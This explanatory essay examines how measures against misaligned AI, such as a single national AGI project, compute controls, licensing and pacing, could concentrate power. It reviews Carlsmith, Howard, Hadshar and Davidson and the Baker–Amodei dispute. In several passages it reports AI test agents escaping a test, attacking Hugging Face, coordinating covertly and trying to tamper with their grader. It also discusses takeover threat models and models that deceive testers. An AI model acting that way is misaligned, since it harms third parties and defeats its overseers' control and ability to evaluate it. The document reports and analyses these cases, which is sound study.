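# How measures against misaligned AI can concentrate power

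## Misaligned AI, concentrated power and the measures at issue

Misalignment and power concentration are two of the large-scale risks researchers associate with advanced artificial intelligence. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Power concentration means a small group, acting through a company, a state or both, comes to make the important decisions without effective checks. Many measures against misaligned AI would reduce the number of organisations able to build or run the strongest systems, or would give someone authority over those organisations. Such measures can add to the power of the organisations that remain or of whoever holds that authority.

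These organisations are mostly frontier developers, meaning those that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

### Misalignment and AI takeover

To build a modern AI model, developers choose an architecture, training data and a measure of success, then run a training process that adjusts the model until it scores well. They do not write its behaviour line by line, and the model can become very capable without anyone understanding in detail how it works. Good scores also do not guarantee that the model has acquired the goals its developers intended.

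Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes misaligned behaviour, which results from a problem with a system's objectives, from failures of competence. If a system trying to make money on the stock market misjudges a share price and loses money, it has failed in competence, even though its developers did not intend the loss. Carlsmith likens this kind of failure to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, which even someone very good at the job might do.

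In an AI takeover, misaligned systems gain control that people cannot take back. A system that plans using an accurate picture of the world could find that money, computing capacity and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal. If its goals are wrong, it then has a reason to seek this kind of power and resist correction, and it may also have a reason to behave well while people are testing it. Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises, gave each a rough probability and estimated about a 5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. In 2022 he raised this to more than 10 per cent. He called the original estimate highly unstable, and the breakdown into premises is probably more useful than the overall estimate.

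The concern became a practical one in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models as agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when they hacked their way out of the test, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face runs a platform that developers use to share AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board nobody had authorised.

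Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting AI development to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a comparable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast comes from the head of a competing company, though he says Anthropic has had similar, milder incidents. The incident fits Carlsmith's distinction well, because the agents succeeded at something their developer did not want rather than breaking down. It was also a long way from takeover, since people regained control and could study what the agents had done.

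### Degrees of concentrated power

Power is already unequal, though within limits. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men hold around $1 trillion. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

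Power could become more concentrated to varying degrees. In the mildest case, one or two companies dominate the market for AI. This is a familiar problem, and governments can still tax the companies, regulate them or break them up. In a more serious case, one organisation has systems that nobody else can match and keeps the best of them for itself. More serious still, a group uses such systems to seize a government or another major institution. In the most severe case, a few people make all the important decisions about the future. 80,000 Hours calls only this last case "extreme" and points out that even a successful coup would fall far short of it, because no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all of those decisions.

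AI could make power easier to concentrate because large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Those people have to be persuaded, or at least kept from objecting, and they can leak, strike or refuse an order. A group that could do the same work with AI systems would not face that check. Governments also have an economic reason to look after citizens who work and pay taxes, and that reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most government revenue.

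Who holds the power makes a difference too:

- A company might grow so rich, or so necessary to the state, that officials could no longer restrain it.
- A state might take over AI development and use it against its own population or against other countries.
- An individual ruler might command military AI systems that developers had trained to obey a person and not the law.

A measure meant to restrain one of these holders of power can strengthen another. More government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges.

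The evidence is weaker for more extreme concentrations of power. Market dominance is common, and coups happen, although almost never in mature democracies. The case for the most extreme outcomes rests on reasoning about technology that does not yet exist, and 80,000 Hours describes the economic routes to them as quite speculative.

### The race argument

Much of the case for having fewer developers, or slower ones, starts from competition. Carlsmith gives the reasoning in roughly these steps:

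1. Time and effort that a developer spends on making a system safe slow down its work on making the system more capable.
2. Being ahead brings profit, prestige or strategic advantage, so each developer fears falling behind.
3. A developer that would have been careful with a secure lead accepts more risk in order to keep its place.
4. Its rivals respond by accepting more risk themselves, which puts new pressure on the first developer, and so on until each of them either tolerates the danger or drops out.

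Most of the harm from a failure would fall on people outside the AI developer, so a developer that considers only its own interests will take risks that society as a whole would refuse.

Having more developers is a separate problem, because some will be less careful than others and a single careless one may be enough to cause a disaster. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 2 per cent, that is about 4 per cent for two developers and 18 per cent for ten. These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because, as Carlsmith notes, the safety of different systems can be correlated. If alignment turns out to be easy for everybody, or if the standard methods fail everywhere for the same reason, the number of developers matters much less.

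Together, the two strands suggest that the world would be safer with fewer developers or slower ones. A sole developer would have no competitive reason to skimp on safety, as 80,000 Hours concedes even while warning against concentrated power. But having fewer developers means removing competitors, whereas a slowdown that binds everyone could in principle leave them all in the race.

People inside the industry report this pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and each country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement is good evidence that developers feel unable to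 stop by themselves, but weaker evidence of how much safety work they have cut.

Carlsmith also raises a serious objection to his own argument. Drug companies compete hard to be first, yet they generally do not race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and customers keep standards high enough. If the same could work for AI, a dangerous race would be a reason for better rules and not necessarily for fewer developers. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues that competition can also encourage safety. When a particular safety practice draws a recruit to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He still regards the race to the bottom as very real.

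### The lead from automated AI research

How much a race matters depends partly on how far ahead the winner can get. The main reason to expect a large lead is that AI systems are starting to do AI research. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described how this could end in systems that design, build and train more capable successors on their own, in a post that Axios covered in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, and a very rapid version is called an intelligence explosion.

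A simplified case shows how automating research could widen the gap between two companies. They progress at the same speed, with one three months ahead, until the leader automates its research and doubles its speed. By the time the follower does the same three months later, the leader has made what used to be six months' worth of progress. The leader is still three months ahead in time, but its lead in capability has doubled. The gap keeps growing if each improvement speeds up the next, but the follower catches up if the gains run out early.

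METR estimated that by late 2026 Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite these figures and now expect that in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company will be able to do better with automated researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. Anthropic defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with the increase plausibly attributable to AI, and said that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic already has.

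OpenAI's figures broadly support the same conclusion. Kahn reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that the company's agents do three days' work for every day that its human researchers do. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents finish 46 per cent of multi-hour research tasks without help but fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up or release a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), but the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

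Both risks depend on this process. Faster progress leaves people less time to examine each generation of models before the next one arrives, which makes misalignment easier to miss. It could also put one developer too far ahead for rivals and regulators to catch up, after AI has replaced many of the developer's employees who might have objected. So far, the evidence supports the worry about speed better than the worry about one developer getting far ahead. Amodei describes the acceleration as starting across the industry, and if several companies speed up together, one won't necessarily get far ahead of the others.

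### The measures and the motives behind them

The proposals at issue differ in how many developers they would leave standing and in who would hold authority over them. Each has a rationale in terms of misalignment:

- A single project, in which only one organisation in a country or alliance may train the strongest models, would remove the rivals whose presence tempts a developer to cut safety work.
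- Controls on compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI, would limit how many organisations can reach the frontier and give governments a physical means of slowing those that do.
- Limits on open weights, the model parameters that some developers publish for anyone to download, run and modify, would keep capable models away from people who might remove the safeguards or run the models without supervision.
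- Release licensing would let a public authority hold back a model until its developer had shown that it was safe enough.
- Pacing, a deliberate slowing of the strongest models by agreement or by law, would give alignment research time to keep up.
- Outside evaluators, audits (including checks for hidden loyalties to a person or group) and stronger defences across society would catch or absorb failures while leaving many developers in place.

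Limits on weights, chips or access are often called nonproliferation, because they are meant to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands. The opposite approach, resilience, is to build defences on the assumption that capabilities will spread.

Several of these measures also have supporters who are mainly worried about dangers other than misaligned AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) proposes restricting access to the most dangerous models as a remedy for malicious use, alongside better biosecurity and legal liability. For "rogue AIs", its term for systems that escape human control, it mostly suggests research into how to keep AI controllable. The categories overlap somewhat, since a malicious person could release an uncontrolled agent on purpose. But an argument for closed weights based on bioterrorism does little to show that they would prevent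 an AI takeover, and anyone weighing the measure against the power it concentrates needs to know which danger it is meant to reduce.

Chip controls raise the same difficulty with foreign rivals. According to the news outlet Semafor, Amodei argued in an earlier essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, and he mentioned controls on chip exports to China in that context. In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei opposes a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping export controls. A lead over China could allow time for extra safety work, but it could equally be used to move faster, and the controls do not determine which.

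Commercial interest also needs checking. Amodei says Anthropic has been accused for years of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they should restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that an unrestrained race among a handful of companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and observes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the AI industry police itself, and this would apply even if Amodei's concern were entirely genuine.

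## The argument that the two risks are entangled

The case for weighing misalignment and power concentration together has four premises:

1. The leading measures against misaligned AI work by cutting the number of organisations that can build or run the strongest systems, or by giving someone authority over those organisations.
2. With fewer organisations, or a stronger authority above them, it becomes more likely that somebody will hold power that nobody can check.
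3. This increase is large enough to matter beside the reduction in misalignment risk.
4. No added safeguard reliably cancels the increase.

The conclusion is that people who choose measures only by their effect on misalignment will choose some of the wrong ones.

Most of the measures already described, and some others, work in the way the argument assumes. A list of possible controls in Clark's newsletter includes tying models to particular hardware and tracking important AI researchers. But the same list includes protection for whistleblowers, which need not put any developer out of business. The argument therefore applies to many safety measures, but not to all safety work.

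Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if some alternative works nearly as well against misalignment and concentrates less power. Without one, a measure that adds a great deal to somebody's power could still be the best available. 80,000 Hours thinks there could be such an alternative, in some combination of domestic regulation, international coordination, technical progress on alignment and AI tools that help people work out what is true.

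### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that the two risks are entangled has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that safety measures have side effects on who holds power. This is easy to accept, since almost any regulation has some such effect, but it gives nobody a reason to change their plans.

A stronger claim is that the side effects change which measure is best. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a single project would lower the chance of an AI takeover by three percentage points and outside audits would lower it by two. If the single project also raised the chance of lasting, unchecked power by two points and the audits did not, the audits would be the better choice for anyone who thought the two outcomes equally bad. The four premises support this stronger claim, which matters most for policy.

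Progress on one of the two risks can alter the other, but the strongest claim, that it always does and so nobody can prioritise them separately, goes too far. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which misaligned AI may disempower humanity, while fully aligned AI would give the people controlling it unparalleled power. 80,000 Hours adds that people who want to seize power may hold back while they fear that the AI could turn on them, so solving alignment would remove a deterrent. But some useful work leaves power roughly where it was. Researchers who publish an experiment in which a model deceives its testers, for example, help with misalignment without giving anyone new authority.

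### Five channels from safety to power

A safety measure can add to somebody's power through at least five channels:

- Fewer rivals: if a new company needs permission to train a model as good as the best existing ones, the companies that already have such models face less competition.
- Narrower access: a developer's staff can use the full model while everybody else gets a limited chat service.
- Merger with the state: a government that brings AI development into its military puts the strongest models and the armed forces under the same commanders.
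- New enforcement powers: an agency that can block a dangerous model can also threaten to block a harmless one for political reasons.
- Secrecy: a laboratory that hides its research from thieves also hides it from legislators and journalists.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its authority over exports to require a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use the company's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models, according to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*. Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 for every user in the world. The restriction was temporary, but it helped prompt the British government to assess the consequences of losing access to the best American models, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. The legal basis was national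 security, so the episode is limited evidence about measures against misalignment in particular, but it illustrates how much one agency's decision can affect people in other countries.

A company can restrict access without relying on the law. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when users seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed course after researchers objected. Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to set it. Because the government and Anthropic both backed down, these cases are good evidence that the channels exist, but not that they lead to anything extreme.

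### How the argument developed

The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of the argument on Econlib (2008), before the current debate about AI. He warned that people who turned to world government to prevent global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse one. He gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork.

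Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the machine learning teaching group fast.ai, applied similar reasoning to AI in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them. Many of its authors had connections with OpenAI or Google. Howard argued that the proposals could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society.

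Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a model able to attempt almost any task will never help someone do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service. But people with the full model can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build better models, so they pull further ahead of everybody else. Anyone who wants money or power then has a strong reason to get hold of a full model, by stealing one, training one or rising to the top of an organisation that has one. He thought the licensing board might itself become the most powerful group in the world.

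Howard argued that if AI progress levelled off, the rules would be unnecessary and some companies would capture a fairly valuable market, which he thought people could live with. But if AI became the most powerful technology in history, the gap between those with full models and those without would be enormous. His argument is awkward for supporters of regulation, because the more powerful they expect AI to become, the more they should worry about who controls it. Howard preferred to regulate risky uses, require disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models so that more experts could look for dangers.

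The claim that controls cannot stop models from spreading is in tension with the claim that controls will concentrate power. Howard answers that large companies, governments and criminals would all get full models, while the law-abiding public would not. This is coherent, but it describes a world with many powerful groups rather than one group ruling alone.

Later events have weakened parts of the essay. Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model can do no harm until someone uses it. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was using them. Howard also thought that an organisation could train its own frontier model for about $100 million, which every company in the Fortune Global 2000 could afford. Konwinski now puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. At that cost, fewer organisations could get around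 restrictions by training a model themselves, which weakens Howard's claim that restrictions are futile but strengthens his worry about how few people would have full access.

By 2024 some people working on AI safety were making a related criticism of their own field. Its usual tactics include raising money, seeking influence in governments and companies, and keeping research and model weights private, all of which increase the field's power whatever the motives. Outsiders cannot easily check those motives, so they tend to judge a policy by how it changes the balance of power, and even a good policy is likely to provoke a backlash. Amodei has since described similar distrust among the general public. In an August 2026 post, covered by Ma (2026) in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, he wrote that people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking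 up some new way to screw them over".

This criticism concerns the premise about safeguards. As control over AI becomes more valuable, people who are very good at winning power struggles will compete for it, so the careful people who set up an institution cannot count on staying in charge. Officials may not be much of a check either. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the discussion of his *Third wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) that political insiders find it hard to oppose the growth of state power effectively. The government insiders he talked to leaned most strongly towards seeing AI risk as a kind of anarchy, and people who see it that way are likely to find central control attractive. His evidence was his own conversations, so it is only suggestive.

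The argument also came to cover well-meaning people who hold power. Critics of a single dominant AI project argued in 2024 that it would wrong everybody else even if it treated them kindly, because they would have no way to make it do so. Its leaders might also become worse people, since people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can object. 80,000 Hours points out that rulers whose power was secure would face no repercussions for breaking their promises. A government run by AI systems could also preserve a leader's values after the leader's death.

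### The exchange between Baker and Amodei

The argument became the subject of a public quarrel in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that, according to several people he trusted, Amodei had said Anthropic might at some point be the only private company in the world. Kahn reports that an Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas also denied it and said that the company feared the concentration of economic power most. Baker's claim is hearsay, so it is weak evidence.

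More generally, Baker argued that if AI is dangerous, society has only two options. It can concentrate AI in a few companies and politicians because it is too dangerous to spread, or spread it as widely as possible because it is too dangerous to concentrate. Baker favoured spreading it, because trusting absolute power to be benevolent has rarely turned out well. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also supported open models. According to TechFeed, he argued that society needs AI systems with varied values for the same reason it needs varied media.

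Baker assumes the premise about safeguards by offering a choice that excludes a central authority others could restrain. The newsletter *Taxi Driver* called the contrast "a little black and white", and Amodei called it a false choice in a reply on X.

In part of his reply, Amodei denies that safety rules have to leave fewer competitors. He says that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. His examples include SB 53, a California AI safety law that he says exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. His preferred form of pacing would hold back only the very best models and let other developers catch up. This is a good answer to the worry about fewer rivals, but a weaker one to the worry about enforcement powers. Anyone able to slow the leaders has authority over some of the world's most powerful companies, and Karpf would still want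 to know who should have it.

Amodei also disputes the premise that no safeguard is reliable. He compares regulators to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice. He argues that institutions at their best "vest power in ideas rather than people". If a new AI regulator worked like a good court, its power would have checks. But good courts depend on independent judges and on governments that obey their rulings, and Baker's side has no reason to assume that an AI regulator would start out with either.

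Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate power whatever the regulations, because of scaling laws. These are the observed patterns by which models improve as developers use more compute and data, so the organisations with the most resources can build the best models. He thinks open weights help somewhat but mostly shift power towards whoever has the most chips. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) describes the same trend, noting that computing became smaller and more distributed in the 1970s, whereas AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. The post calls concentration of power, in the hands of a few organisations or of the AI itself, a possible "default path".

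If this is right, power would concentrate even without safety measures, which counts against the premise that they add much to the risk. But their effect could still be large, because the same measure could do more damage in an industry that is already concentrated. Removing one of four leading developers, for example, reduces competition more than removing one of forty. Testing the premise requires comparing the world with a given measure to the world without it, and scaling laws only help describe the world without it.

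David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and a co-host of the podcast, wrote a long reply to Amodei. He called an agency that approved models a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that license American drivers, and predicted that it would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. These objections concern the burdens of regulation and would apply even if power concentration were no danger. His charge of regulatory capture, which draws on the economist George Stigler, is more relevant. If he is right, a law that appears to restrain the leading companies would protect them, which supports the premise linking safety measures to unchecked power.

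Kahn sided with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to comply with many rules. He conceded that big chains probably find compliance easier and that the car industry is fairly concentrated, but he said regulation is not the main reason for that concentration. His examples suggest that ordinary safety rules do not concentrate an industry very much, which also challenges the premise about size. They are less reassuring about measures whose purpose is to limit who can have the strongest models. An AI company might also become powerful enough to ignore its regulators, which a restaurant is unlikely to do.

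### Objections from other directions

Konwinski disputes that concentrating AI development makes it safer. He accepts that advanced AI could be catastrophic but thinks safety comes from finding and correcting errors. Medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. If only a few secretive companies can study the best models, fewer people will notice what is wrong with them. Closing off the frontier would then do less against misalignment than its supporters expect. It might even be worse than openness for both misalignment and concentration of power, in which case there would be no trade-off. Konwinski wants a research commons that would give scientists from many institutions computing power on the scale of the leading companies, though he admits it could not match the largest companies' budgets.

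His examples are less reassuring about an AI takeover than about the smaller failures that might come first. Engineers can learn from a plane crash because the rest of the world carries on, but an AI takeover would by definition leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

The transition to a single AI developer could be dangerous, even if a world with one developer might be safer than a world with several. 80,000 Hours points out that if the winner stands to take everything, powerful people may accept more risk and act more aggressively to avoid losing. A plan for a single project could therefore make the race worse until it was clear who would run the project. This possibility casts doubt on the premise that such measures reduce misalignment risk, and it gives opponents of concentration an argument that does not depend on how the winner would behave.

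*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not establish that catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. This is a fair demand, and it is hardest to meet in the mildest cases, where a dominant company is still constrained by courts and elections. The paper also doubts that wide diffusion of power is automatically safe.

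*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* goes much further. It is guardedly optimistic about a future in which one person or a few people control superintelligent AI, because people tend to become better over time in good circumstances, and it considers near-perfect power and knowledge the best circumstances. If so, a small fall in takeover risk might outweigh even a large rise in the concentration of power. The historical record is discouraging. 80,000 Hours notes that under the Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. 80,000 Hours also allows that rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to repress anybody, though spite and fanaticism would remain. No past ruler has been that secure, so history cannot settle the question, and it seems unwise to rely on the optimistic answer when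 a mistake could be permanent.

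## A single national or international AI project

A single project would reduce the number of developers more than any other measure, so it is a good test of whether a measure against misalignment can do more harm than good by concentrating power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson analysed the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people can.

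### What counts as a single project

*Should there be just one western AGI project*, a note by Hadshar and Davidson, considers centralising AI development either by merging all the existing Western projects or by shutting down all but the leading one. In the comments on a forum copy, one of the two defines centralisation more exactly, as only one organisation doing pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Other companies could still adapt the finished model and sell services based on it. "Western" mostly means American here, because Hadshar and Davidson see no plausible AGI developers outside the United States and China. They count Google DeepMind as American because most of its data centres are in the United States.

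Regulating several developers does not meet this test, however strict the rules are. If five companies each need a licence for a large training run, an official can stop any of them, but five organisations still have a frontier model and know how to build another. One commenter objected that rules detailed enough to decide who trains which models, when and by what methods amount to centralisation. The objection is fair as far as authority is concerned, because the licensing body would be powerful. But that body would not have a model of its own, and the companies it restrained could take it to court or expose its mistakes.

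### Racing among American companies

A single project would have no domestic rivals to race against. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that AI companies publish danger thresholds at which they say they will stop, but that Anthropic's policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A sole developer could set one threshold and stick to it.

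Hadshar and Davidson expect a smaller benefit than this suggests, because a single project might not reduce racing much compared with several well-regulated companies. Teams inside the project might compete with each other, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also make AI safer, because rivals have reasons to inspect each other's systems, publish safety research and build models that customers can trust.

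A commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project* saw little sign of this healthier kind of competition, saying that companies had shared hardly any safety research relevant to their products and had weak safety policies. After OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the commenter added that several companies were selling models that blatantly lied, and that many customers had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. The co-author agreed but changed his mind only slightly, because he did not expect a government-led project to do much better by default. He had also become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six.

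The same commenter had another argument for fewer projects, which would apply even without a race. The commenter compared each project to a draw from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned systems, so that each one adds a separate chance of disaster, as in the earlier calculation with ten developers. The commenter thought a single misaligned system could be enough, because it is easier to destroy humanity than to protect it.

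Respondents pointed out that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment. A single responsible company could share a solution, or publish experiments alarming enough to change how everyone else behaves. The co-author would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it, because the single project would leave a 60 per cent chance that nobody had a solution. Another reply was that a misaligned system would be more dangerous as the only powerful AI than alongside powerful aligned ones.

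The case for a single project depends heavily on how quickly one bad system could do irreversible damage. The co-author thought that good examples would matter more for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. If so, the case for a single project gets stronger as AI improves, which is also when controlling the project would be most valuable.

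### Racing with China

Merging the American companies would not end the race with China. Hadshar and Davidson think this race depends mainly on the size of the American lead, because a country that is well ahead has time to stop and examine its systems. A merger would pool the companies' chips, which should speed up American development. That early speed could let the project slow down at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence.

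But China could merge its own developers in response. As a made-up example, if the United States were six months ahead and gained three more by pooling its chips, but China gained four by doing the same, the American lead would shrink to five months. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could also slow the American project, and China might try to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had promoted the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to justify a pause. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect unclear, though their best guess is that the race would intensify.

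One commenter thought Hadshar and Davidson had missed the most important consideration, that a single project would massively slow progress. They had counted bureaucracy against centralisation because it might cause the United States to lose its lead. But a slower project appeals to people mainly worried about misalignment because it gives researchers more time.

The commenters found little conclusive historical evidence that centralisation slows research. The Manhattan Project was fast, but hardly anyone in the West had been working on an atomic bomb before it, so it was not a merger of existing efforts. Nuclear fusion may be a better comparison. According to one commenter, many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, until supporters of a single expensive reactor design won most of the funding and progress became very slow. Another replied that the materials and electronics of the time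 had held fusion back, and that this difficulty probably led to the centralisation. Even if a merger slowed the United States down, this would help with misalignment only if China did not overtake it with a less careful project.

### Security of the model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. A single project would give thieves fewer systems to break into and could use the government's best security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that stopping determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help.

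A commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project* used invented numbers to illustrate the security advantage of a single project. In the example, a foreign intelligence service has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the project's weights. If there are three companies instead, the service has to divide its resources, and its chance against each one falls to 33 per cent. But its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 1 − 0.67<sup>3</sup>, or about 70 per cent. The calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent and that each company's model is equally worth stealing.

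Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but they expect it to face more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, before its defences are ready. A big enough project could also be more exposed to spies than the companies it replaced. If the government merged three laboratories of 100 people each and then expanded the merged project to 1,000 people, spies would have hundreds of new people to target.

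They also argue that several projects need only be secure enough, not as secure as a single project would be. In the comments, one of them expected the American government to be able to give two to five projects the second-highest level of protection on a five-level scale, and perhaps the highest. If that is right, security is a reason for the government to help the projects, but not to merge them. They think centralisation is more likely to keep model weights from ordinary criminals and smaller states than from China, which has greater skill and would have more reason to steal them.

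### Power

The authors are more confident that a single project would concentrate power, though not about how much. It would take over resources that had belonged to several organisations, and it would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, such as a secret loyalty trained into its models. It would also be closer to the government, since the president can pay much more attention to one project than to several.

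If a single project developed AI, everyone outside it would probably get less use out of the technology. Competing companies have to sell good products soon and at a reasonable price, whereas a sole developer can keep its best systems for itself. One commenter thought this hardly mattered, since people could wait a few more years for the benefits. The authors replied that they were worried about the imbalance of power during those years, which would make totalitarianism more likely.

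A single project would add less to this danger if one company would dominate anyway, or if the project had well-designed limits. In one unusual case, it could spread power more evenly. If competing American companies would otherwise get so far ahead that the United States could dominate the world, a slow single project might allow China to keep up. Hadshar and Davidson put little weight on this possibility because it depends on many conditions.

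### The verdict and what would overturn it

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good, because of the power it would concentrate. They do not expect it to reduce the risk of AI takeover significantly, since it would provoke China and since regulation could probably deal with the worst of the racing at home. They say they could be wrong if:

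- only a single project could keep its weights secure
- governments are very unlikely to manage to regulate a race among several companies
- China would not speed up much in response, perhaps because it lacks chips
- somebody finds reliable ways to make a single project share its services and to prevent a coup
- AI takeover, or the spread of world-ending technology, is likely enough to outweigh the risks of concentrated power
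- a really good single project becomes politically achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects are bad
- centralisation is going to happen anyway

Their estimate of takeover risk matters a great deal to whether a single project is worthwhile. They put the chance of doom from misalignment at less than 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates, and they have not modelled how this risk compares with the danger from concentrated power. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of takeover by a fifth and add two percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. If the risk of takeover starts at 5 per cent, the project removes only one point of it and makes things worse overall. If it starts at 40 per cent, the project removes eight points and is clearly worth having. People who agree on the rest of the analysis could therefore still disagree about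 whether to centralise.

The paper also predates AI agents' attack on Hugging Face and the acceleration in AI research that METR measured in 2026. These events make misalignment look more urgent, but they don't settle the comparison, because faster research could also widen a sole developer's lead over everyone else.

### Designs that limit the project's power

Hadshar and Davidson think a project's design matters more than whether there is one project or several. They have not seen a plan for a single project that is close to robust enough, and they ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had a huge amount of power. Rules that depend on the project's continued cooperation are weak protection against this. A check is stronger if someone outside the project holds something the project cannot take back.

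A single project could be limited to training models and testing their safety. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, perhaps more than five, which would adapt the models and compete to sell services. Only the project would be making models more powerful, so it would face no pressure from domestic rivals to cut safety work. It could not charge the public monopoly prices or decide alone how people used its models.

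This would remove most of the project's commercial power, but the project would still have the strongest models before anyone else. It would also need to run them internally to test them and to build agents that help with AI research, which are the activities that could produce a large lead. A ban on using the models for anything else would work only if outsiders could see how the project was using them. The private companies would be poorly placed to check, because they would depend on the project for their products and would not know what it was holding back.

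The sales arrangement has a similar weakness even if the project does more than training. When several developers compete, one that refuses to sell its best models loses customers to the others. Only a rule stops a sole developer from refusing, and Hadshar and Davidson point out that such rules are easier to go back on.

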